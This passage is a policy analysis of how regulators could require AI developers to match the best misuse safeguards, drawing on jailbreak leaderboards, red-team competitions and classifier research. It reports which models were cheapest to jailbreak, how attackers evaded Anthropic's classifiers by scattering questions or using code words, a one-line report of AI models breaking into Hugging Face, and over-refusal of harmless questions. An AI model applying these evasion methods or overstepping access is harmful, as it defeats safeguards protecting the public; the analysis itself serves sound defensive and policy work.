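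Even under the more demanding interpretation, the Code lacks most of the parts that a working ratchet needs. It has no common score for safeguards, no rule about whose results count, no lead time, and no one assigned to announce that the state of the art has advanced. Each developer would have to decide for itself when a competitor's new classifier had become the state of the art, and a developer that did not want to pay for one could delay that decision for a long time.

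The Code does give the AI Office much of the information it would need to run a ratchet. Each signatory must describe all of a model's safeguards and their limitations in a report, and must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office can therefore compare safeguards that competitors never see. Signatories must also normally give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can measure how much protection the safeguards add.

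The drafting experts left room for the standard to develop by asking the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency changes in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews on how to comply in light of new developments. Two years would be slow for safeguards, since the UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in resistance between systems released six months apart. The AI Office could issue guidance sooner, for example stating that it no longer regards text screening alone as appropriate for a model with dangerous biological knowledge. This would raise the standard for every signatory without a new negotiation.

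### What the Commission can enforce

The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and the Commission can also restrict access to the market.

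These are powers to enforce the Act, and the Code is only a voluntary way of complying with it. The Commission would have trouble fining a developer just because a competitor had a better classifier. It would have to argue that the developer had failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risk, citing the better classifier as evidence of what was possible. That argument would be strongest against a signatory, because it had accepted the recital about the state of the art.

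It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet told any developer what "state of the art" means for misuse safeguards. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission's announcement just before the enforcement powers took effect described a general duty on the most advanced developers to address risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Xinhua's account includes no explanation of the term and no comparison between companies.

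A competitor might raise the issue. 高 reports that any person or company can now submit a complaint about a suspected breach to the AI Office, and that businesses that build on someone else's model have a separate channel. A developer that had spent heavily on activation detectors would have an obvious motive to complain about one that had not. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the cheaper safeguard was appropriate.

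It may not have the staff to do this often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before the powers took effect. The experts who drafted the chapter had recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100. Stan also quotes a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If the office learns of serious incidents this way, it may also be late to learn of better safeguards.

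### A rising floor for the United States

ARI published its plan for a federal law in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is the clearest safeguard ratchet anyone has proposed for the United States, although it is a policy outline and not the text of a bill. It would cover a developer that meets two conditions:

- The developer has trained, or started to train, a model using at least $10^{26}$ computing operations.
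- It has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

Each covered developer would publish a safety framework addressing five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; hacking; harmful manipulation; the automation of AI research; and AI systems that escape human control. The framework would explain how the developer tests for each danger, which test results would trigger safeguards, and when it would notify the government. The regulator could add areas but not remove any of the original five, because Congress would have written them into the statute.

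So far this resembles the European Code, but here the regulator would set and regularly revise minimum standards for the frameworks. It would draw on the developers' published commitments and research, independent safety research, what government examiners had learned inside the companies, and technical analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department.

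The plan's central sentence is "proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". If a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can raise the minimum for everyone in the next cycle. The regulator can also require more than anyone has demonstrated. Otherwise, developers could keep the floor low by all neglecting the same problem. EPA has a similar power over water pollution when the whole industry performs badly.

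In the earlier five-developer example, the current requirement is 4 hours of resistance, and the developers' safeguards hold out for 1, 2, 6, 10 and 40 hours. A ratchet based on the second-highest score would automatically raise the requirement to 10 hours. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would review all five results and decide. It might choose 10 hours, or 6 if the best safeguards blocked too many honest users, or 50 if its experts thought that was necessary and achievable. In the earlier notation, the plan replaces the statistic $Q(A_t)$ with the regulator's decision but keeps the rule that the floor cannot fall, at least in the sense that each cycle must preserve the public's previous margin of safety.

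This discretion is useful while the tests are still crude, because a regulator can check a lucky result before it becomes a legal duty, whereas a fixed formula would make it one automatically. But the regulator could also leave the floor unchanged, as EPA has done with most of its water limits for decades. ARI's plan guards against this mainly with a fixed cycle, but does not give its length. The plan also lacks a cost test and a deadline for meeting a new floor, so Congress would have to settle three of the most contentious questions when it wrote the bill.

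The plan is somewhat inconsistent about how high the floor should be. ARI's summary refers to standards that "reflect best practices", while the detailed section rejects simply adopting industry best practice or averaging what companies do. The most natural reading is that the regulator starts from best practice. ARI seems to have become more ambitious. Nine months earlier, its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposed that agencies identify best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments and hold companies to them. That standard would also have been relative, but it would have followed the industry more closely.

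The examinations could solve the missing-data problem that can weaken limits under the Clean Air Act. ARI's examiners would visit every covered developer and would presumably find excellent safeguards that the company had never published. They would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private firms might later help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself.

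ARI accepts that a dangerous new jailbreak might need a response before the next cycle, so it would let senior federal officials order a developer to add a specific safeguard, stop a release or withdraw a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A court could uphold it only on substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent. This power would help in emergencies, but a regulator could not use it to raise a floor that had merely become too low.

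The scope of the plan is its weakest part as a ratchet. A developer with an equally dangerous model would be exempt if it had spent $90 million in the past year, or if better methods let it train the model with fewer operations. Attackers could then switch to that model. ARI recognises that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. That would cover models trained more efficiently, but the spending condition would still exempt some small developers, whatever their models can do.

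### A reward for matching the best

Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, announced a bill that uses competition more directly. CAISI would define the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk and identify the models that achieve them. It would raise this standard as the safest competitors improved. A company whose model met the standard for a category of risk would be protected from liability under state law for that category.

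This proposal has most of the structure of a ratchet, but compliance would be voluntary. A developer that fell short could keep selling its model but would remain exposed to state lawsuits, so the incentive would depend on how much developers fear those lawsuits. A large company that sells to banks and hospitals might work hard to qualify for legal protection. A small company with few assets might not bother, even though its safeguards could easily be the weakest. Liccardo also does not explain whether a model would lose its protection when CAISI raised the standard. If the protection were permanent, companies would have little reason to improve the safeguards on models that had already qualified.

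Liccardo argues that ordinary regulation will not work because nobody can fully explain what happens inside an AI model, so safety tests are only partly reliable. But a referee also needs tests to decide which products are safest. The best defence of the proposal is that ranking models is easier than measuring their absolute risk. CAISI could run the same attacks on every model and see which held out longest, without knowing how many real attackers there are. FAR.AI did roughly this for its leaderboard. The ranking would still be wrong if real attackers used methods that the tests left out.

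ARI opposes this plan's reward for developers. Under ARI's blueprint, meeting the federal standard would never give a developer immunity or even a presumption that it had behaved properly. States could also set stricter rules, and a federal requirement would override a state one only if it covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. This difference matters when every developer's safeguards are weak, because a relative standard is then too low. Liccardo's plan would let a developer match the best of them and escape state liability for the harm that followed, while ARI's would still let the injured people sue.

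### Laws that require a plan

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, takes a much lighter approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

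That last phrase is the closest SB 53 comes to a relative standard, but it only requires developers to describe an approach. A developer that finds activation detectors too expensive could say so and keep screening text. The law then holds each company to its own promises. A company with a demanding framework has more promises to break than one with a vague framework, so cautious companies have a reason to write weaker frameworks. A rising federal minimum would counter this, because even the company with the vaguest framework would have to meet it.

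New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Before the New York bill became law, ARI described it as requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable risks. A duty to be reasonable can act as a loose relative standard, since American courts often compare a company's precautions with those of others in its industry. But courts make this comparison after someone has been hurt, and a company can argue that a competitor's expensive safeguard went beyond what was reasonable.

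*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around frameworks of this kind and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The usual argument for them is that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a choice between entrenching ineffective policies by acting early and letting the risks grow by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease that choice by producing evidence. Companies design their own practices and disclose their reasons, and government bodies check the claims.

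This is a good argument against fixing today's classifier design in a statute, but a weaker one against a ratchet, which is supposed to change as the technology does. The two approaches may also fit together, because a regulator that wants to base a requirement on the best safeguards must first know what developers are doing. Published frameworks and verified claims would help to build that reference set, but SB 53 lacks a mechanism for turning the evidence into a higher requirement. ARI points out that the law's text includes a statement that it may become outdated, and that the law addresses this through an annual report from a state agency.

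The leading bipartisan bill in Congress has the same gap. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed outside auditor. But *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the auditor would certify only that the developer complied with its own published framework. The Commerce Department would set standards for the auditors and could step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore pass every audit if its framework promised nothing stronger.

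The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which offered a slightly stronger basis for a best-practice ratchet. Under that draft, outside auditors would evaluate the *adequacy* of a developer's efforts to reduce risk, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. An auditor who had seen several companies' safeguards might well compare them. Roll Call reported that CAISI would also have written "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" on the security of AI systems. If auditors treated those guidelines as the measure of adequacy, and CAISI kept updating them, something like a best-practice ratchet could emerge without Congress requiring one.

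### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of November 2026 describes a voluntary "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices. One might expect his proposals for legislation to turn this into a duty, but they do not. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five things he wants a law to contain:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
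2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".
3. Evaluators work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, perhaps through a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model for that purpose.
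5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Only the second principle could directly force a developer to strengthen its misuse safeguards, and its test is how dangerous the model is. A developer could lag far behind its competitors and still release a model whose risk the government considered acceptable. As with any cap on harm, the government could also stop the developer with the best safeguards if its model were still too dangerous. In practice, this test may be closer to a requirement to match the best than it looks. A government tester would find it hard to accept a risk that a competitor's classifier had already removed at modest cost, so the best available safeguard would tend to influence what counts as acceptable. But the tester would not be required to make that comparison.

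Amodei's reason for wanting a law supports a ratchet fairly well. He argues that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can endanger the public even if the others operate safely. For misuse, that company is likely to be the one with the weakest safeguards on a capable model, which is the developer a ratchet targets. His third principle would also make a ratchet easier to run, since evaluators inside every company could see which safeguards worked.

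On liability, Amodei sides with ARI against Liccardo. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on both points. He is less impressed by the Race to the Top, because he thinks the standard at Anthropic's "top" is far too low. The same objection applies to any rule that bases its standard on the best developer.

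Congress may soon get a chance to choose between these approaches. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. The academics Stanton interviewed disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work on AI safety.

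## How far apart are today's safeguards, and is the best one good enough?

Developers' safeguards differ greatly in strength, so a ratchet would give the weaker developers something better to copy. In July 2026, FAR.AI's researchers could find a reliable way past one leading model's safeguards for about $58, while two other models withstood everything they tried. Making the weaker developers catch up would close off many easy opportunities for misuse. It might still not be enough, because one of the two companies with the strongest results has since decided that its safeguards are too weak for its newest models.

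### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm and colleagues compared the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They started with the 67 techniques on the Minimal Standard's list, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. Their software generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice.

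They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information that has almost no legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical and state the harmful purpose more openly. Testing every attack on every request with four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers worked in stages. An attack first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of another 24, and finally on 54 of the domain's 72, the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

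| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6 percent of the random attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model. Someone with the same experience would therefore need only a few tries. The $58 figure applies to an attacker who has the right tools but doesn't know which techniques work.

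The ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains ranked in almost the same order of vulnerability under the random attacks as under the expert-built ones (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A regulator could therefore run cheap automated attacks on every model and send its few expert testers wherever those attacks did best.

Biology was the exception to the poor results, as the researchers found no universal jailbreak at random there for any of the four models. Expert-built attacks on Grok 4.5 also failed in biology, although the same method had produced ten universal jailbreaks against its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. A developer can evidently repair its defences in one domain and neglect the rest, so a ratchet would need a separate requirement for each domain.

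A more capable model doesn't automatically have better safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an earlier talk, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that differences in ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort instead. If that is right, developers with weaker safeguards could catch up by putting in more effort, which Google and SpaceXAI can presumably afford.

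### How far to trust the scores

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each needs a long series of queries to a live model, which would have cost too much across so many attacks and requests. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes the result as a minimum that any model on the market ought to meet. The tests also took place entirely in chat, so they may have missed weaknesses that appear only when a model can run code and use websites.

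An automated grader judged whether each attack had worked. The researchers checked it against human judgements of 600 responses, and its results matched theirs 89 percent of the time. It counted only 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes. An attack could therefore miss the threshold of 54 successes out of 72 requests in a domain even if it had really passed. For example, if an attack worked on 65 requests, a grader with that miss rate would count only about 50.

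The good results in biology are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the grader missed a third of the successes there. At that rate, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 48. The errors are probably not spread so evenly, since a full and detailed answer is easier to recognise than a borderline one, and the grader did count ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3.

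The comparison between companies is more reliable than the totals. The grader missed nearly the same share of successful jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and Gemini, so this error didn't favour either. Its miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because human reviewers confirmed no successful jailbreaks in the 200 responses they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Those two models are earlier versions than the ones on the leaderboard, but the result supports the finding that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards are much stronger.

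The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's headline figures divide the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and by that measure Grok's weakest domain is cyber, at $24. A more elaborate estimate in the technical report discounts near-copies of the same attack and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. It puts Grok's cyber safeguards at $206, making cyber the most expensive of the four domains where random attacks succeeded. Both methods rank the companies in the same order, so a regulator could more reliably use such a test to compare developers than to enforce a fixed price.

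The test cannot identify the best safeguard, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero. One could be ten times as strong as the other and the scores would not show it. A ratchet based on the best score would need a harder test that separates the strongest safeguards, such as the number of hours experts need to break them, which the UK AI Security Institute measures.

FAR.AI's score also doesn't penalize models for refusing harmless questions. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a rival index that counts both harmless requests answered and harmful ones refused. A ratchet would need a similar measure for its cost test. Otherwise, the quickest way for a developer to take the lead would be to make its model refuse biologists' harmless questions too.

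### Newer models

Developers have released several new models since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4 percent in chemistry and 2.9 percent in biology. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7 percent in chemistry and 6.2 percent in biology.

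The gap between OpenAI and Google looks much smaller on Gray Swan's test than on the FAR.AI leaderboard. Google may have improved, but the tests also measure different things. Gray Swan counts any single success, whereas FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most of a domain. Even low success rates matter if an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 to have a 50% chance of at least one success in biology against GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. However, one success might answer only one question, and the developer might ban the account first.

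Gray Swan also holds public competitions, in which participants can adapt their attacks as they go. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8 percent of them. Even the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3 percent of attempts, while the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed in 11.4 percent.

Safeguards can also change without a new model. The nonprofit SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers on its set of 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some benign. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers about a month from early October. Most models' scores changed little, but the share of benign questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 percent. The 37 percent figure suggests that strong safeguards can keep honest users from getting answers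 to many harmless questions. The jump means that a regulator could not rely on a test from the day of release.

A leading developer's safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that OpenAI supplied with its biological classifiers switched off, so that SecureBio could test the refusal training alone. In one of SecureBio's biological tests, the variant rarely refused requests that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the weaker refusal training. This is a good reason to have several layers of safeguards, and to make even the developer with the best record repeat its tests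 for every release.

### The Minimal Standard

The same 67 techniques define FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get detailed help with any of the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues recommend several defences, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, but developers can use whatever works.

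This relative standard counts a safeguard only once more than one developer has it in production, so the Minimal Standard works roughly like a ratchet based on the second-highest score. In the earlier example of five developers, it would require 10 hours rather than the leader's 40.

FAR.AI has put off adaptive attacks to a later version of the Minimal Standard, and adding them could make it much harder to meet. Unlike a legal ratchet, the standard has no timetable for revisions, no lead time and no penalty. Governments could supply a penalty fairly easily. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that they make the standard a condition for public contracts, which would put pressure on any company that wants to sell to them.

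Failing the standard is much stronger evidence than passing it. When a model fails, the testers have an attack that works, and other developers' models are known to withstand attacks of the same kind. The developer can't reasonably say that the weakness is hypothetical or that nobody knows how to fix it. A pass shows only that none of the attacks the testers tried worked.

A short calculation shows how much room that leaves. If a share $p$ of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 random draws would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

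$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\text{ percent.}$$

A model with no failures in 1,000 tries could still be vulnerable to almost 0.3 percent of the more than 100 million possible combinations, or about 300,000. The true number for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably far lower, because the expert's 500 attacks also failed. But the calculation covers only combinations of the 67 listed techniques, not adaptive attacks, unpublished techniques, or kinds of harm outside the five domains.

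The danger to the public may also be smaller than the number of jailbreaks suggests. The researchers checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help someone build a weapon. The specialists who reviewed the requests sometimes disagreed about whether those on chemistry and explosives had legitimate uses. But without a jailbreak, almost every model refused almost every request in those two domains, so a successful jailbreak still shows that an attacker can get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

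### Why the weakest model matters most

The strongest argument for a ratchet is that attackers can choose. Someone whose request Claude refuses can try GPT, then Gemini, then Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race between the attacker finding a vulnerable model and either giving up or attracting the attention of security staff. If the attacker knows which model is easiest, the cost of misuse is simply the lowest cost among the models that are capable enough to help:

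$$C = \min(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n)$$

With FAR.AI's headline figures, $C$ is $58, the cost for Grok. If Anthropic made Claude ten times as hard to jailbreak, $C$ would still be $58. If SpaceXAI only brought Grok up to Gemini's level, $C$ would rise to $278. If Google and SpaceXAI both matched the two leaders, it would rise to over $14,000. These costs assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so they are useful for comparison but do not show what a real attacker would pay.

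Voluntarily leading on safeguards therefore has limited value on its own. A company can spend heavily on better safeguards and barely reduce total misuse, because attackers switch to other companies' models. It also loses some honest customers to competitors that block fewer questions.

The argument depends on attackers knowing which model is weakest and being willing to switch to it. Some will not switch. For example, a person who already pays for one chatbot may try only that one and give up after a few refusals. Against such attackers, each developer's improvements help even if other developers make none. The FAR.AI leaderboard may slightly reduce the number of such attackers because it names the weakest models, although a determined attacker could have identified them by trying each one.

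Which safeguards matter most also depends on which models are capable enough to help cause serious harm. When several companies have similarly capable models, the weakest safeguards matter most. But if only the newest Claude could give decisive help with a pathogen, Grok's weaknesses would not matter for that purpose, and public safety would depend on Anthropic's safeguards alone. A ratchet is of little use when one company is that far ahead, because it has nobody to match.

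Downloadable models, whose weights are public, are a more serious problem. Davies reports that they were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than models hosted on companies' own servers. Because users can strip out the safeguards, a downloadable model that can help with a given kind of attack brings $C$ for that attack close to zero, whatever Google and SpaceXAI do. A ratchet for hosted models can then protect the public only against attacks that downloadable models can't yet help with. Those may still include the worst attacks, but the protection lasts only until downloadable models catch up.

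### When the best is too weak

If the ratchet worked and every developer matched the strongest safeguards on the market, misuse would be much harder, but the remaining risk could still be unacceptable. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models suggests that this is a practical concern. CyberScoop reports that the pause had already delayed some launches when Amodei announced it on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

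This release pause is separate from the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced the same day. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company will use the training delay to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. Only the release pause is about misuse classifiers, and it has no announced end date.

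Anthropic was one of the two companies whose models FAR.AI could not break, so a purely relative standard would probably have let it release the new models with its existing classifiers. The evidence is limited because it is the company's own account, and Anthropic has not said what level the classifiers must reach. Announcing caution can also be good for business. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the news of the training delay. But delaying a product has costs, and a company has little obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own safeguards.

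The underlying problem is that the best safeguard improves as fast as defenders make progress, while the protection a model needs depends on how dangerous it is. There is no reason for the two to rise at the same speed. A simple formula for the expected number of extra attacks per year makes this clearer:

$$H = N \times b \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who seriously try to misuse the model each year, $b$ is the share who get past the safeguards, and $u$ is the chance that the model's help then leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

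Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year try to get a model's help with an attack, 1 percent of them get past the safeguards ($b$), and the help leads to an attack in 1 case out of 1,000 ($u$). The expected number of attacks is 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. The developer then releases a much more capable model, which raises $u$ to 1 in 20. With the same safeguards, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If a competitor then invents a classifier that halves $b$, and a ratchet requires everyone to match it, the expected number falls to one every 20 years. The ratchet has worked as intended, but the risk is still 25 times what it was before the new model.

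Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard far too low, but he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. He is mainly worried about the more powerful systems that Anthropic is trying to build. Even someone more optimistic about future safeguards can agree that being the best in the industry does not establish that a model is safe.

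Amodei has suggested legislation that would bar developers from training or releasing a model above a certain level of ability unless its protections have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a rule could stop the leading developer as well as its competitors, but someone would have to decide how much protections must improve for a given increase in capability.

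### What a safety case would add

A safety case could help with that decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in the conditions where people will use it. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must prepare one. For AI misuse, the developer would estimate each part of the formula above and show that the result stays under a limit, preferably one set by the government.

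Suppose that the limit is one extra attack per 1,000 years. In the invented example, the new model has 200 would-be attackers a year and leads to an attack in 1 of every 20 cases where they get help. The safeguards must therefore stop all but 1 in 10,000 of them:

$$b \leq \frac{0.001}{200 \times 0.05} = 0.0001$$

The developer could not realistically show this with jailbreak tests alone. By the same reasoning as for the 1,000 random attacks, it would have to watch about 30,000 realistic attackers fail before it could be 95 percent confident. It would also need other evidence, such as evidence that experts take weeks to find a universal jailbreak, that its monitoring usually leads to a ban within a day, and that novices who get answers still make mistakes in the laboratory. It would also need a plan for responding to new jailbreaks, because one publicly posted jailbreak could invalidate the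 argument overnight.

Like the cap on residual harm described earlier, this kind of argument relies on very uncertain inputs. If 2,000 people try each year instead of 200, the risk is ten times as high. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose the lower number, and an official who suspects it is wrong may have no better estimate.

What counts as *extra* risk also matters. SpaceXAI's competitors could each argue that releasing a poorly protected model would add almost no risk, because attackers can already use Grok for $58. SpaceXAI could say the same about them once their models were on sale. Every developer's safety case would then look valid even though the public had no protection. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to measure the risk their model adds to a world in which attackers have no similar model. A ratchet also helps, since a developer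 that has to match the best safeguards cannot use a competitor's poor ones as an excuse.

The two approaches therefore work better together. The relative standard sets a minimum that a regulator can check by testing models against each other, even when nobody agrees on the absolute risk. The safety case covers the situation where that minimum is too low. In the notation used earlier, with $S(m)$ for the resistance that model $m$ needs in order to stay under the limit on risk, the requirement for that model becomes

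$$R(m) = \max\{Q(A),\ S(m)\}.$$

In the example with five developers, a ratchet based on the second-highest score requires 10 hours of resistance. If the safety case for a moderately capable model shows that 5 hours would be enough, the developer must still reach 10, which guards against an over-optimistic estimate. If a far more dangerous model needs 60 hours, even the leader, whose safeguard resists for 40, has to wait before deploying it.

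## How would a new classifier or training method become everyone's duty?

Before a regulator can turn a good laboratory result into a legal duty, it needs to know whether the result is real, whether other companies could reproduce it, and whether they could afford to. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best case to follow, because two papers a year apart give figures for both their strength and the extra computing they need. That extra computing fell from about 24 percent in the first version to about 1 percent in the second. The drop would make a legal requirement much harder for developers to oppose, since they could reasonably fight a rule that raised their running costs by a quarter.

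### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic trains these classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals for chemical weapons. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Software translates and rewords these examples and wraps some in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise forbidden topics in disguise. Anthropic also adds harmless requests from contractors to keep the classifier from learning to block too much.

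The company uses this material to fine-tune two language models. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. When a new danger appears, staff can add it to the rules and generate training examples without waiting for real attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours and submitting 113 reports. None of the reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial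 product.

The researchers then built a practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

These are good figures, but the bounty participants had not attacked this version. The paper showed that one system could withstand determined attackers and that another was practical to run. A regulator that combined the best number from each would set a requirement that no product had met. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

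### The 2026 version

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their own design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the design's main weakness was that one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the request. These disguises also made the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74 percent correct to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another.

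The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious attacks, but it needed 50 percent more compute. To reduce that, they split the screening into two steps. A classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first classifier never refuses anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

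In the final version, an activation detector takes over the cheap first step. Researchers call this kind of detector a linear probe. For each token $t$, it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

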